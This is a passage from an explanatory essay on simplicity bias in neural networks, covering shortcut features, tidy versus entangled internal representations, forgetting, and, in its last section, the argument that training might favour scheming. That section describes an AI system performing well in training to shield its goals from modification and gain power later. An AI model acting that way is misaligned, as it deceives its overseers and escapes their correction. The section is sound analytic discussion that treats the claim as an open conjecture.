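These choices are in line with Occam's razor, because the simple and complex rules fit the data equally well. But when Shah and colleagues made the simple number less predictive, the networks kept relying on it, even though the best single cut was then right only 95% of the time and each of the other numbers still allowed perfect accuracy. Occam's razor doesn't justify this, because it applies only to hypotheses that fit the data. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem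 on these datasets.

Shah and colleagues only conjectured that this happens more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut such as a digit or a coloured band. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks could do worse on some groups merely because those groups' examples were more complex for the network, even when every group had the same number of training examples.

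### One picture from two networks

Two networks can compute the same function in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each image by mapping the position of each point to a colour. The researchers took a network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

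Since the inputs are only positions, the researchers could also draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry before the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole image.

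Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of structure unified and factored, because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the second kind fractured and entangled. They checked whether the trained network had a tidy structure spread across many units, but found no sign of one. The comparison covers only three small images, and the researchers chose which weight changes to illustrate, although they published all of them.

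This is consistent with the finding that networks with random weights favour simple functions, because most of the weight settings that produce a simple function may be untidy. A short description doesn't guarantee a tidy structure either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed version of the skull might have no separate control for opening the mouth.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder. The evolutionary method behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks in an earlier experiment, when researchers gave it a particular image as a target. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and they had found symmetrical patterns long before anyone bred a skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version in which AI models chose the images. The network behind one of its skulls was less fractured than the one trained by gradient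 descent, but it had no separate controls for the eyes or mouth.

It is harder to tell whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early model, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When they replaced these with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. They take this as evidence that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but its correct answers don't show whether it had one mechanism for all objects or several that all worked.

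### Whether a tidy structure helps

The difference between the two skull networks matters if they have to go on learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, first tested this with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. A tidy network can calculate it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They compared hand-built networks of this kind with networks trained in the usual way. They then trained both kinds on only positive values of x, while gradually changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, 20 times. When tested on negative values, the hand-built networks had forgotten much less.

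The bred networks for the skull and two other images showed the same advantage when the researchers repeatedly retrained each one on only part of its image. Adding spare units made the networks forget more. A tidy structure didn't help when the new task had a different pattern, such as a saw-tooth wave instead of a V.

A tidy internal structure doesn't determine what a network predicts beyond the data, either. Lehman and Stanley point out that the V between x = −1 and x = 1 is also part of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent the V or the wave neatly, but at x = 2 the V gives y = 2 and the wave gives y = 0. Sally and Lisa had the same problem with the bus.

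How orderly a network's internal structure becomes depends on how the network is made smaller, not only on its final size. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and then retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard methods of removing weights did not have this effect, even when they made the networks equally small. The result also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed from one image to another.

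A more direct approach is to reward compressible internal activity during training. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, used a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that the second could reconstruct accurately. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. On division modulo 97, a transformer generalised in about one-twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the method cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures don't include the computation needed to train the second network.

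The second network learns what counts as regular while the first is still training. As with DreamCoder's library, learning partly shapes the measure of simplicity that guides it.

### Whether training favours simple goals

Some AI safety researchers apply similar reasoning to the goals an AI system might acquire. They worry about scheming, in which a system performs well in training as part of a plan to protect its goals from modification and gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the case for expecting this. One argument, developed by Evan Hubinger and others, appeals to simplicity:

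1. Among systems that perform equally well, training favours simpler ones.
2. A scheming system can perform well with almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because good performance serves its plan.
3. A system that shares its designers' goal must represent that goal, which may be complicated.

The argument's conclusion is that training favours scheming. If the two systems behave identically throughout training, the data can't distinguish them, just as examining emeralds before t can't distinguish green from grue. The argument therefore depends entirely on the inductive bias.

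How simple a goal is also depends on the language in which we measure it. The relevant length is what a network must add to the concepts it already has, even if "what the designers want" might take many pages to spell out in English. For example, a sorting program takes 32 function calls in DreamCoder's starting language and 5 in the language it learned. A network trained on a lot of human writing may already represent helpfulness and honesty, because they help predict what people write. A goal that refers to those concepts could then be as short as any other.

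Supporters can answer that a scheming system still has more possible goals. Suppose a network has about a million concepts, so that 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. If 1,000 of these would work as a schemer's goal and only one matches what the designers want, the schemer's goals together are 1,000 times as probable, which is equivalent to an advantage of about 10 bits.

Whether 10 bits matters depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. A network with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits, so 10 bits is less than one weight. Scheming also requires a system to work out how each task serves its long-term plan, and the mechanism for this could easily take more than 10 bits. But the 10 bits would matter a lot if each extra bit halved a system's probability, as Mingard and colleagues found for the functions of some small untrained networks.

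Experiments have shown that small networks can favour simple functions, rely on simple features and replace memorised answers with a general procedure. None of them measured the length of a goal or how much training penalises a longer one. The claim that training favours scheming because schemers can have simpler goals is therefore still a conjecture.

Carlsmith doubts some uses of simplicity here. He considers whether training on longer tasks would make a system more likely to acquire very long-term goals, but doesn't think a five-minute limit is clearly simpler than a one-month limit. He also warns that researchers may be wrong to assume that advanced networks will pursue clear goals at all. If a network's behaviour comes from a patchwork of separate mechanisms, like the one behind the trained skull, it may have no single goal whose length we could measure. But the network that learned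 modular addition also began with a collection of memorised answers, which a single procedure replaced later in training.
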